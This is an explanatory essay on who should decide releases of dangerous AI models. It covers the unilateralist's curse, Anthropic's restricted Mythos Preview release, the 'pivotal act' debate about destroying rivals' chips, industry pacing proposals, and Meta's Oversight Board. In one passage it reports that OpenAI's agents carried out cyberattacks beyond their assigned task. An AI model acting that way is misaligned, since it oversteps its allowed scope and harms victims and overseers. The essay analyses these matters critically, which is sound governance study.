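All these figures assume independent errors, but developers who use the same public tests may all miss the same danger. A simple way to model this is to suppose that all five sometimes share one judgement, so they are right or wrong together. The table shows how often the group makes the wrong decision if each developer is still wrong 10% of the time.

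| Correlation between errors | One developer is enough to release (or to block) | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 25.5% | 5.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The unilateralist's curse is milder when developers' judgements are correlated, because five developers who think alike are effectively one. Voting is also less useful for the same reason. If the developers suspect that they share a blind spot, they would gain more from an outside evaluator who uses different tests than from a sixth developer who uses the same ones.

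### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity* for anyone who is acting for the common good and could start or block something regardless of what others in the group want. Such a person should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's tendency to act (or block) too often. The paper describes three ways to do this.

The simplest approach is for everyone to share their data and reasoning before deciding. However, developers may not know who else has a similar model, and detailed results about how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. People also often still disagree after seeing the same evidence, as the long discussions between AI forecasters showed.

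The second way requires no communication. Each developer asks what it should believe if its own decision determined the outcome. Suppose half of all releases like this one are harmful, and each of five developers judges correctly 90% of the time. A developer that judges the release safe would ordinarily be 90% confident. But if any other developer also judged it safe, the release would happen whatever this developer did. Its choice makes a difference only if the other four all judged the release harmful. In that case the odds that the release is safe are 9 × (1/9)⁴, or 1 to 729, so the developer should hold back.

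But if every developer reasons like this, the others' restraint is weaker evidence that they saw a danger, because they may only be cautious. Bostrom and colleagues therefore calculate the threshold that would serve the group best if everyone used it. In their example, where the typical error is 1, a lone developer should go ahead if its estimate of the value is above 0. With two developers, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four the threshold is 1.

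*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that agents who reason well are much less subject to the unilateralist's curse, and that people are wrong to think of it as affecting every group of agents. Bostrom and colleagues agree that ideal reasoners could escape it, but doubt that real people can do the necessary calculation, because they rarely know how many others are in the same position or how large everyone's errors are.

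The third way is deference in action, where developers let an agreed procedure decide. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any procedure would remove the curse. Even letting the tallest person in the group choose would work, because only that person's error would count. Bostrom and colleagues prefer existing laws and institutions where these work, and a majority vote where they don't. If a vote is impossible, people can try to predict how it would have gone and act on that. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists created their own procedure by stopping research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

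Deciding who should vote is harder. Bostrom and colleagues usually imagine a vote among those able to act, who are at least easy to identify. But some developers may have decided years ago that models like this were too dangerous to build, and a vote among those who built them anyway would leave out the people most likely to object. The hospitals' patients would also have no vote, although the release affects them most. On the other hand, it seems unfair to count the vote of a developer that plans to release its model whatever the result.

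### The case for mavericks

Conformity can also prevent actions that would turn out well. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of the other people with access presumably thought a leak would do harm, so a vote among those with access would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history doesn't clearly favour their principle, since many advances began with people who defied their contemporaries.

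The paper offers several replies. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed. A vote that included the wider public might have favoured Ellsberg. And in periods when people were too deferential to authority, the curse could have pushed them towards the right amount of independent action. This last reply seems to me the least useful for AI, because developers compete to release models first and are not too deferential.

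Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often manage the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug can safely be optimistic, because years of trials will catch most of the side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small risks of enormous harm, for weakly regulated activities and for new technologies, and that future AI belongs in all three groups. A large company can put a new product in front of huge numbers of people before any regulator reacts, so it has more reason than a small one to doubt its first judgement.

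### GPT-2 and Mythos Preview

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 but withheld the largest version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released progressively larger versions over the following months. Two recent graduates published their own replica in August, before OpenAI released the full model in November. OpenAI could delay the model's spread only until someone else who was able to build it disagreed with the decision to withhold it.

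Anthropic made a similar decision about a far more capable model on 7 April 2026. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the model might power cyberattacks if software makers couldn't first test it against their own defences. The company therefore gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. It also quotes Anthropic as saying it did not plan to make this model generally available, but eventually wanted users to be able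 to deploy models of the same class safely.

Willison (2026) supported the decision in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Willison is an independent software developer, the kind of person the restriction kept out, so this endorsement is more persuasive than a partner's would be.

Roughly 50 organisations received access. Anthropic later wanted to add about 70 more, and the White House opposed the expansion. Some people also gained access to the model without authorisation.

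The unauthorised access shows why the size of the group matters. Suppose each organisation has an independent 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use the model. The chance of at least one such failure is about 39% with 50 organisations and 70% with 120. These figures are only illustrative, but the arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, except that the failures come from carelessness rather than misjudgement. This gives some support to the White House's position. But each new organisation can also repair flaws that the first 50 would never look for, so the added risk of unauthorised access has to be weighed against the benefit of those repairs.

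The White House's opposition also changed how the decision is made, since Anthropic could originally expand access whenever it chose. If the White House can effectively block an expansion, a beneficial one needs both of them to judge it correctly. With a 10% chance of error each, they would wrongly block it 19% of the time, compared with 10% for Anthropic alone, but the chance of approving a harmful one would fall from 10% to 1%. Whether a second veto is worthwhile therefore depends on which mistake would be worse. It also depends on the White House judging the risk independently, and a government that wants the model for its own use may have other reasons to limit access.

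Critics had a different objection, that one company had chosen who was protected. A bank on the list could search its own systems for flaws, while a small hospital off the list had to wait. Amazon and Google were both partners and investors in Anthropic, so outsiders could reasonably ask how it had drawn up the list. Anthropic's best answer is that the partners make software nearly everybody uses. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, the hospital benefits too if it installs the update. But that doesn't help with specialised software, such as the programs that run hospital equipment, if its makers have no access. Anthropic could have answered the hospitals better by publishing its criteria for choosing partners and giving excluded organisations a way to apply.

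The main argument for withholding a model is that the developer can reverse the decision. If Anthropic was too cautious in April, it could offer the model more widely in May. If it had released the model and been wrong, attackers could have used the flaws they found before Anthropic cut off their access, and nobody could have undone the damage. This difference in reversibility is greatest for models that people can download.

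But withholding a model can also do permanent harm. If criminals attack a hospital through a flaw that Mythos Preview would have found, later access does not undo the attack. The argument therefore supports a short delay with a clear purpose, such as repairing widely used software, much better than an indefinite one. The benefit of delay also shrinks as other developers catch up, and Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon.

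The five-developer situation did not really apply to Anthropic while no other developer had a comparable model. Its rivals could not release the same abilities, so their silence was no evidence that they thought release unwise. The chance of error depended on Anthropic's judgement alone, with no vote among developers to reduce it. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a government agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei pointed to Mythos Preview as evidence that the company's earlier approach of mainly supporting transparency laws was no longer enough.

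### Developers who would stop everyone else

Some people concerned about AI have argued that a careful developer should go much further than withholding its own model. They say that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could cause human extinction if its makers get it wrong, and that some developer eventually will if they are all free to continue. They conclude that the first developer to build safe AGI should use it to stop all the others, for example by destroying their computer chips. People call this a *pivotal act*.

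Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, accepts the danger but rejects the conclusion in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). Critch mainly argues that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A developer would have to hire people who are willing to sabotage other companies, and those people would find it hard to cooperate with outsiders or trust new colleagues. Rivals would learn of the plan as staff changed jobs, fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and race harder to reach AGI first. If the developer succeeded, its staff would feel pressure to act quickly, before anyone could stop them.

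Critch also thinks the argument overlooks other people who could help. A developer will probably build systems with surprising abilities before it reaches AGI. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they can help bring in regulation. Critch agrees that humanity may need a way to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but doesn't think AI developers should be the ones planning it.

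John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied that governments had seen plenty of evidence about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, and still hadn't banned it. He argued that AI should be even harder to regulate, because people understand it much less well than plagues and there is far more money in it. He also said Critch needed to show that a plan involving many governments had a better chance of preventing extinction, and not just list the drawbacks of a unilateral plan. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act in isolation, when nobody could prepare for it without first causing fear and panic. Another commenter asked what the developer would do after destroying the chips. Governments would treat it as an enemy and rebuild their factories, the commenter argued, so it would need an AI strong enough to defeat their armed forces, and building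 that safely might be nearly as hard as solving the whole problem of AI safety.

In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many companies and states should each carry out part of the change. Together they might make the internet far more secure and install devices that could disable computers running rogue AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague, since somebody would still have to monitor the world's computers and deal with countries that refused to take part. Another reply distinguished two meanings of "safer". Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator blocked tests that might have been faulty. This reduced the risk of harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did more harm overall. A developer that refuses to act alone may likewise avoid causing a disaster without making one less likely.

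The unilateralist's curse strengthens Critch's argument. If several developers are prepared to disable the rest, the first to act will probably be the one that most overestimates the danger from others or the safety of its own system. Its mistake would also be very hard to reverse. Wentworth's doubt about governments is still serious, and it applies equally to the less drastic forms of coordination that developers proposed in 2026.

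### An agreement to slow down

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei asked developers to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he did so then because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

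The essay proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's. The evaluators matter because a developer will be reluctant to slow down if it suspects its rivals are only pretending to.

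Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the proposals soon afterwards. Altman committed OpenAI to accepting evaluators. Musk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new abilities out of public products. That would limit misuse by customers but do little about the danger Amodei described inside the companies, where AI helps build more AI.

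Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. He had argued against a slowdown two days before the essay appeared (Parekh, *'All Together Now' in AI*, 2026). A few days after it, at a conference where Amodei repeated the proposal, Huang's advice was to "run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so a slowdown could cost it sales, but Amodei's company might gain from one. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would protect large developers from newcomers who can't afford to comply. Neither interest shows who is right about the risk, but both are good reasons to look for evidence from people who don't stand to gain.

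On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers across the United States. They claimed that the companies had broken antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, by coordinating a slowdown that would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs cited the public exchange of 12 September and a July statement in which senior employees of several developers mentioned the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

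The subscribers object to competitors agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down on its own. But individual restraint fails in the five-developer example, where four hold back and the fifth releases. An agreement could fix that, but it could also let companies with a shared interest in less competition present it as safety. A vote among four competitors leaves out their customers, just as a vote among those able to release a model leaves out the patients. The suit therefore raises a fair question about who should make such an agreement, even if its account of how to achieve safety is weak. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers do not oppose the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, which leaves room for a solution.

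Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. His essay, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports Altman's reply that developers needn't wait for an exemption before starting safety work. Both could be right about different activities. A developer can admit evaluators or publish its test results on its own, but a joint limit on how fast everyone improves their models looks much more like the agreements antitrust law exists to prevent. A waiver would be easier to defend if it covered the exchange of safety evidence, required a public record where security allowed, and excluded prices and customers.

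Governments were less receptive than the developers. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. This is some evidence for Wentworth's view that demonstrations of danger do not reliably persuade governments to act.

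Amodei published a second part on 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei still argued that voluntary measures were not enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. He called for a law allowing regulators to block dangerous training, internal use or releases. He also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors, with an exception for safety work.

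Some critics thought this proposal too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported much of the proposal but said that developers had not given evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If so, the evaluators can't fully reassure one developer that another is keeping its word. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the opposite complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He said that the plan depends entirely on the regulator, and that Amodei had written nothing about how to keep its officials honest.

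Le Pogam's objection applies even if the officials are honest. A single regulator that misjudges one release in ten has a 10% chance of approving a harmful one. That is much better than the 41% chance when any of five developers can act alone, but much worse than the 0.9% under a majority vote. The regulator could get closer to 0.9% by consulting several evaluators who work independently and publishing their disagreements. A national regulator also doesn't solve the problem between countries. If five countries each had a regulator with the same 10% error rate, and a model released in one could harm all of them, the chance that at least one regulator would approve a harmful release would again be 41%.

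## Who is entitled to object, and what process they are owed

The votes and regulators discussed so far leave out most of the people who would suffer from a bad release, including the patients and the small hospitals. Whether the developer has to answer them depends on their *standing*, meaning a recognised entitlement to object, to receive an answer or to take part in the decision. Someone can have one of these entitlements without the others. For example, a stranger who reports a dangerous flaw deserves a hearing but not a vote.

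### Four grounds for standing

The most obvious ground for objecting to a decision is being affected by it. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, count as public stakeholders any outsiders who are affected by an AI company's products, depend on them, or have an interest in how the company deploys them. For a general-purpose model, that is nearly everybody. The political philosopher Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle is also circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what people decide, which depends on who takes part. He concluded that a strict version would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Cohen and Suzor avoid this by accepting that different groups should be able to contest different decisions to different degrees. A developer could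 likewise owe a detailed answer to hospitals that rely on its model, but only a published explanation to people the model barely affects.

People have a stronger claim to object when they bear a risk they never agreed to. Unlike the developer's customers, who accepted its terms, the patients never agreed to anything. Their claim can't amount to a veto, because every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable rule in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003): you may expose a person to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Pedestrians gain from a society with ambulances and delivery vans. Patients might similarly gain from a model that helps their hospital find weaknesses in its network. But the identity check keeps small hospitals from using it that way, so their patients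 bear the risk without the benefit and, on Hansson's rule, have the strongest complaint of anyone in the example.

People who hold public office can object on behalf of those who are too scattered or too busy to do it themselves. They have standing only on matters their office covers, and sometimes they lack power even there. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system and made specific demands, and found that regulators sometimes have to act like ordinary protesters. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, did not comply with European privacy fines, and regulators could do little because it had no offices or assets in the European Union.

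Relevant knowledge also entitles people to object, even if they have no personal stake. In the cases Pi and colleagues studied, unions, professional bodies and employees often objected before anyone was harmed. A developer should listen to a researcher who can bypass its identity check, even if the researcher lives on another continent and will never use the model. Ignoring the researcher would be foolish, though it wouldn't necessarily wrong anyone.

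### Why knowing best is not enough

Raz's usual test of authority is whether people act better by following it than by judging for themselves, which can seem to support developers who claim the final say because they know their models best. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he starts with two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator should weigh the reasons that already apply to them, and they should then follow the ruling, since arbitration would be pointless if they went back to arguing about those reasons. Raz later limited the test to matters where deciding well is more important than deciding for yourself, which excludes choices such as whom to marry.

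The same government can therefore have authority over some people and not others. Raz thought an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. A developer could claim to be in the same position, but the claim is more convincing for drugs the pharmacologist takes than for drugs the pharmacologist sells, because buyers need a check that doesn't depend on trusting each seller. The claim also ignores what other developers will do. In the earlier example, five developers who each relied on their own judgement let a harmful release through 41% of the time. Even a developer that understands its model better than the regulator may therefore prevent more harm by accepting a common rule. If so, the rule has authority over that developer by Raz's test.

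In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know best should therefore have power over others. Someone can be correct about what we should do and still have no right to make us do it. A doctor may know which operation is best, and the patient may still refuse. Estlund thinks that political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and that reasonable people will disagree about who is wise enough to rule. Even a better-educated group might share biases that nobody has noticed. For instance, a safety team of well-paid engineers might underestimate how hard an identity check is for a hospital with one part-time IT worker, and never find out because they all know the same kind of hospital.

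Estlund's point also applies to objectors. An evaluator who finds a real flaw doesn't gain the right to stop the release, and neither does a patient whom the release would harm. Both are owed an answer from whoever has authority over it. If nobody legitimately has that authority, they are entitled to have someone create a body that does.

### When experts and the public see different risks

Regulators have argued about expert and public opinion for decades, because the two often rank dangers very differently. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described a survey in which members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The laypeople expected nuclear power to kill few people in a normal year, but they also cared about how dreadful, unfamiliar and uncontrollable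 an accident would be, so the difference was not simply that they overestimated the deaths.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that governments should be wary of acting on public fear. People judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and if the outcome is frightening enough they hardly consider how unlikely it is. A government that follows their fears may spend heavily on a small, vivid risk while a less vivid one kills more people. Sunstein would let the public's values guide policy but leave factual questions mainly to experts.

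In *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's book, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) replied that beliefs about risk depend on people's ideas of a good society. People who prize private enterprise tend to doubt environmental dangers, while people who resent inequality tend to believe in them. Experts have such values too. A regulator that dismisses a fear as a factual mistake may therefore be dismissing the values behind it. Sunstein answered that values influence beliefs largely through the same mental shortcuts, so the beliefs can still be wrong.

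Sunstein's position works well when a belief can be checked. If patients think the model can switch off a ventilator without anyone asking it to, and it can't, the developer should correct them rather than average their estimate with its own. But if they understand that the chance of an attack is 1% and still think a death caused by a criminal using a commercial product is worse than a death from a power cut, an expert has nothing to correct. An overseer can often separate factual mistakes from differences in values by giving objectors the best available facts and asking what they still object to. If Kahan and colleagues are right, people will be slow to accept facts from those whose values they distrust, so patients may believe a hospital engineer more readily than a developer.

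### Objections from people with something to gain

Most objectors want something for themselves. The hospitals want easier access, and a company that sells security software might want the model kept off the market. Disqualifying objectors for self-interest would exclude the people with the most at stake, while the developer, which profits from the launch, would still take part in the decision.

American federal courts require a person who brings a case to have a personal stake in it. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservationists challenged a rule that they said put animals overseas at risk. They hoped to go back and see the animals some day but had no definite plans, and the Supreme Court decided that this was too vague to count as an injury to them. A judge with a stake in a case must step aside, so a stake can support a person's claim to object while undermining their claim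 to decide. AI developers don't need a rule as strict as the one in *Lujan*, which would exclude a researcher on another continent who has no personal stake.

The developer can tell a legitimate objection from mere self-interest by asking whether the reason would still matter if someone with nothing to gain had given it. The hospitals' complaint would, since anyone can see why a hospital needs to be able to test its own network, but the security company's wish to protect its sales would not. If the same company shows how to fool the identity check, though, the developer should test the method and fix the flaw. The company's motives matter only for statements that nobody else can verify, which the developer should give less weight.

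### Four conditions for a fair decision

Once the developer knows whom it must answer, it needs a process for doing so. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin designed one, *accountability for reasonableness*, for American health insurers, which refuse to pay for some treatments and have no public mandate to make such choices. *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002) sets it out. It suits AI developers because they are also private organisations that impose limits on people who never chose them. Each of its four conditions would change how the developer in the hospital example handles its release.

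Publicity requires the decision-maker to publish its decision and its reasons. The developer would have to publish the identity check, the 1% estimate and the threshold it used. It should also say what the estimate leaves out. It can withhold instructions for breaking into networks, but then someone outside the company should read them in confidence and confirm that they justify the decision.

The reasons must also be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. A hospital that thinks the check is too strict can still accept that keeping criminals out is a relevant reason for it. But hospitals have no reason to care about the developer's margins, so the developer can't justify its decision by saying that large customers are more profitable to verify. Cost can sometimes be relevant, though. If the developer can afford only 500 checks a month, it may reasonably start with the organisations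 that protect the most patients.

Revision and appeal let people challenge the decision and have it changed when new evidence or arguments appear. A hospital that fails the check should be able to appeal to a reviewer who had no part in the refusal and must answer by a deadline. If 40 hospitals fail for the same missing document, the developer should change the rule rather than let them in one at a time.

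Enforcement means someone makes sure the decision-maker meets the other three conditions. A promise on the developer's website is weak because the developer can edit it. A contract with the hospitals would be stronger, and so would a regulator that can fine the developer for ignoring appeals.

Gibson, Martin and Singer (2005), who studied how hospitals set priorities, proposed a fifth condition, *empowerment*, because powerful participants could dominate a process that appeared fair. The small hospitals in the example face this problem, since a rural clinic may not have time to fill in the appeal form, while a bank can send a lawyer. Cohen and Suzor similarly treat the ability to organise as a requirement for contesting AI decisions. A hospital association could bring one appeal on behalf of all its members.

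A developer could meet all these conditions and still release a dangerous model. Daniels and Sabin intended the conditions for choices on which reasonable people will keep disagreeing, so meeting them doesn't replace safety testing.

### Whether fair process makes bad news acceptable

The psychologist Tom Tyler studied why people accept decisions that go against them. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and 804 of them again a year later. Their view of the police and courts depended heavily on whether they thought officials had treated them fairly, and less on whether they had won. The elements of fair treatment Tyler identifies include a chance to speak (*voice*), neutral decision-making, respect and signs that the authority means well. Explanations help because they let people see that the decision was neutral. Abiri draws on these findings to argue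 that an accurate AI system can still seem arbitrary to people who don't know the reasons for its decisions.

People who like an outcome may call the process fair for that reason, so interviews can't establish which influences the other. Experiments are better at this. Greenberg (1994) studied 732 clerical workers whose employer was about to ban smoking. The announcement varied in how thoroughly it explained the ban and how much concern it expressed for smokers. Smokers accepted the ban more readily when the announcement was both thorough and considerate. Heavy smokers liked the ban least, but their acceptance rose the most. Non-smokers reacted in much the same way to every version. Like the heavy smokers, the hospitals bear most of the burden of a safety rule, so a careful explanation should matter more to them than to customers who pass the check easily.

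In a laboratory study by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), an experimenter set work targets for 179 students. Some could give their opinion beforehand, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change the target, and some had no say. Those who spoke beforehand rated the process fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who had no say did. A company could exploit this by holding consultations that seem fair but change nothing.

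The benefits of fair process also have limits. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) reports a large number of experiments in which fair procedures helped people accept decisions, but whether they liked the result mattered far more. And imitating fairness can backfire. After Australian police improved drivers' opinions of them by following a respectful script at roadside checks, MacQueen and Bradford (2015) tried a similar approach in Scotland. Trust did not rise, and drivers were less satisfied than they were with ordinary checks. The researchers later suggested that this was partly because officers resented how their managers had introduced the trial.

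A developer should therefore expect a fair process to reduce opposition but not end it. The better reason to listen to the hospitals before deciding is that they may know something the developer doesn't, which is true even if they stay angry.

### Developers as judges of their own rules

Several works from 2026 rate AI companies poorly by these standards. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI on six criteria from political theory. The voluntary safety commitments of leading developers failed on four, including legitimacy and accountability. Rost's main criticism is that developers define what safety means, test whether they have achieved it and interpret the results. For example, when Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025, some observers thought it had weakened several commitments, but no outside body could demand a justification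 or impose a penalty. Rost gave the US regulator of medical devices the top rating for accountability because it reviews evidence before devices go on sale and can order recalls.

Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgements, and they predate developers' September promises to admit outside evaluators. Those promises, if kept, address the testing part of the charge but do less to change who writes the rules. An evaluator who can only report a breach also cannot penalise it.

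Anthropic's *constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have. It drew a similar complaint. Abiri's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026) praises the document's seriousness and openness but argues that publishing a document does not make its authors answerable to the people it governs. Nossel, in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, makes the more practical criticism that it gives users no appeals, remedies or outside review. Nossel wants users to have clear rules, an explanation when a decision seriously affects them, and a way to contest harmful answers or unexplained refusals.

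More broadly, Abiri proposes that institutions the public already recognises should help set the rules for AI, that companies should give reasons in a form local people understand, and that anyone with a complaint should get an impartial second look. Explaining every answer a model gives would be impractical, so Abiri would accept stable published principles, with short letters of explanation for decisions that have serious consequences. For the hospitals, a one-page letter identifying the missing document would be more useful than an 80-page statement of values.

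Pi and colleagues also found that institutions avoided answering challenges by denying responsibility, playing down the harm, restricting people's ability to complain, defending the algorithm, hiding information, making small concessions, or delaying. Some challenges still succeeded. Protests by British students, for example, forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their exam grades. But an institution can concede in public and then do very little, so the researchers advise campaigners to treat getting a promised change carried out as a separate stage that needs its own pressure. The longest record of this problem at a technology company comes from Meta.

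### What Meta's Oversight Board can and cannot do

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. The Board began work in 2020, and its members include academics, journalists and civil society figures. It chooses cases from users' appeals. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* reports that the Board's rulings on whether a post stays up bind Meta, but its recommendations for changing the rules do not. Meta must respond publicly to each recommendation within 60 days and may reject it.

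In a June 2026 case, the Oversight Board used both powers. Users had reported an AI-generated sexualised video that impersonated a real woman, but Meta left it up even after an appeal. The Board ordered Meta to remove it. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* reports that the Board also asked Meta to treat such impersonations as non-consensual by default and to let trusted friends report them on a victim's behalf. Meta had to remove the video but could refuse to make these changes, which would protect other people.

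The Oversight Board's binding power also reaches very few people. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), users and Meta submitted 558,235 cases that year, and the Board issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 cases. Most of its influence therefore has to come from its recommendations. The report lists the status of those recommendations as of August 2025.

| What happened to the recommendation | Number |
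|---|---|
| Published information shows Meta carried it out | 60 |
| Published information shows Meta carried out part of it | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done this or already did, without published proof | 47 |
| Meta declined, in some cases after a feasibility study | 46 |
| Meta left it out or reworded it | 26 |

By the Board's main count, Meta had implemented, had made progress on or was already doing 74% of 317 recommendations. (The table's rows add up to 315, and the first four come to 77% of that, so the figures don't quite agree.) There was proof of full implementation for only 19%, or 34% including partial implementation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives 80% of 326 recommendations, but this includes any that the company has only committed to "exploring the feasibility of implementing".

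Meta can mark a recommendation "complete" after carrying out only part of it. After Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to track what was spreading on its platforms, the Board asked it to make sure the replacement was as good. The Board's test was whether at least 75% of researchers and other users surveyed said they could carry on their work. In an appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta called the recommendation partly implemented, marked it complete and said it would give no further updates, without citing any survey result. Meta had only partly carried out at least six of the eight transparency recommendations it marked complete in that report.

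Critics can fairly call some of this theatre. Cohen and Suzor describe how companies consult people on narrow questions while keeping control of the agenda, and Meta has made some of its largest decisions that way. In January 2025 it ended its US fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hate speech. The Telegraph India's *Meta's oversight board slams hasty policy shift on misinformation, hate speech* reports that the Board complained Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". Meta did ask for advice before expanding Community Notes beyond the United States. The notes let users write corrections to misleading posts. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, reports that the Board advised Meta to exclude some countries, including repressive ones, or to use great caution there. In September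 2026 Meta began testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua, as a step towards ending fact-checking there. The Board urged Meta not to treat the notes as a replacement for fact-checking, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*.

But the Board has changed things that matter to users. On its recommendation, Meta began letting people who break certain rules for the first time take a short lesson instead of a penalty. Nearly 3 million people started the lesson within three months, and most finished it. Meta also agreed to label AI-generated content, although Engadget's *Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* reports that Meta has not accepted many of the Board's later recommendations on labelling. This suggests that a company is more likely to follow an advisory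 body's advice when it is easy to carry out or suits the company than when it would reduce the company's control.

European law has secured some changes that advice did not. The European Commission found that Meta's complaints system did not let users explain why they were appealing or submit evidence. Punto Informatico's *DSA* reports that in November 2026 the Commission accepted Meta's promise to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. Meta has four months to comply or risk a fine. These changes are small, but they give users what Tyler calls voice, and Meta can't declare them complete on its own.

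The Oversight Board now wants AI developers to accept outside review as well, and wrote them an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Its model would suit disputes about individual accounts. A similar body could order a developer to admit a hospital that the identity check had wrongly rejected, or to restore a banned user. It would need the evidence, which outside reviewers often lack. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) notes that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms were unable or unwilling to give the Centre the content it needed.

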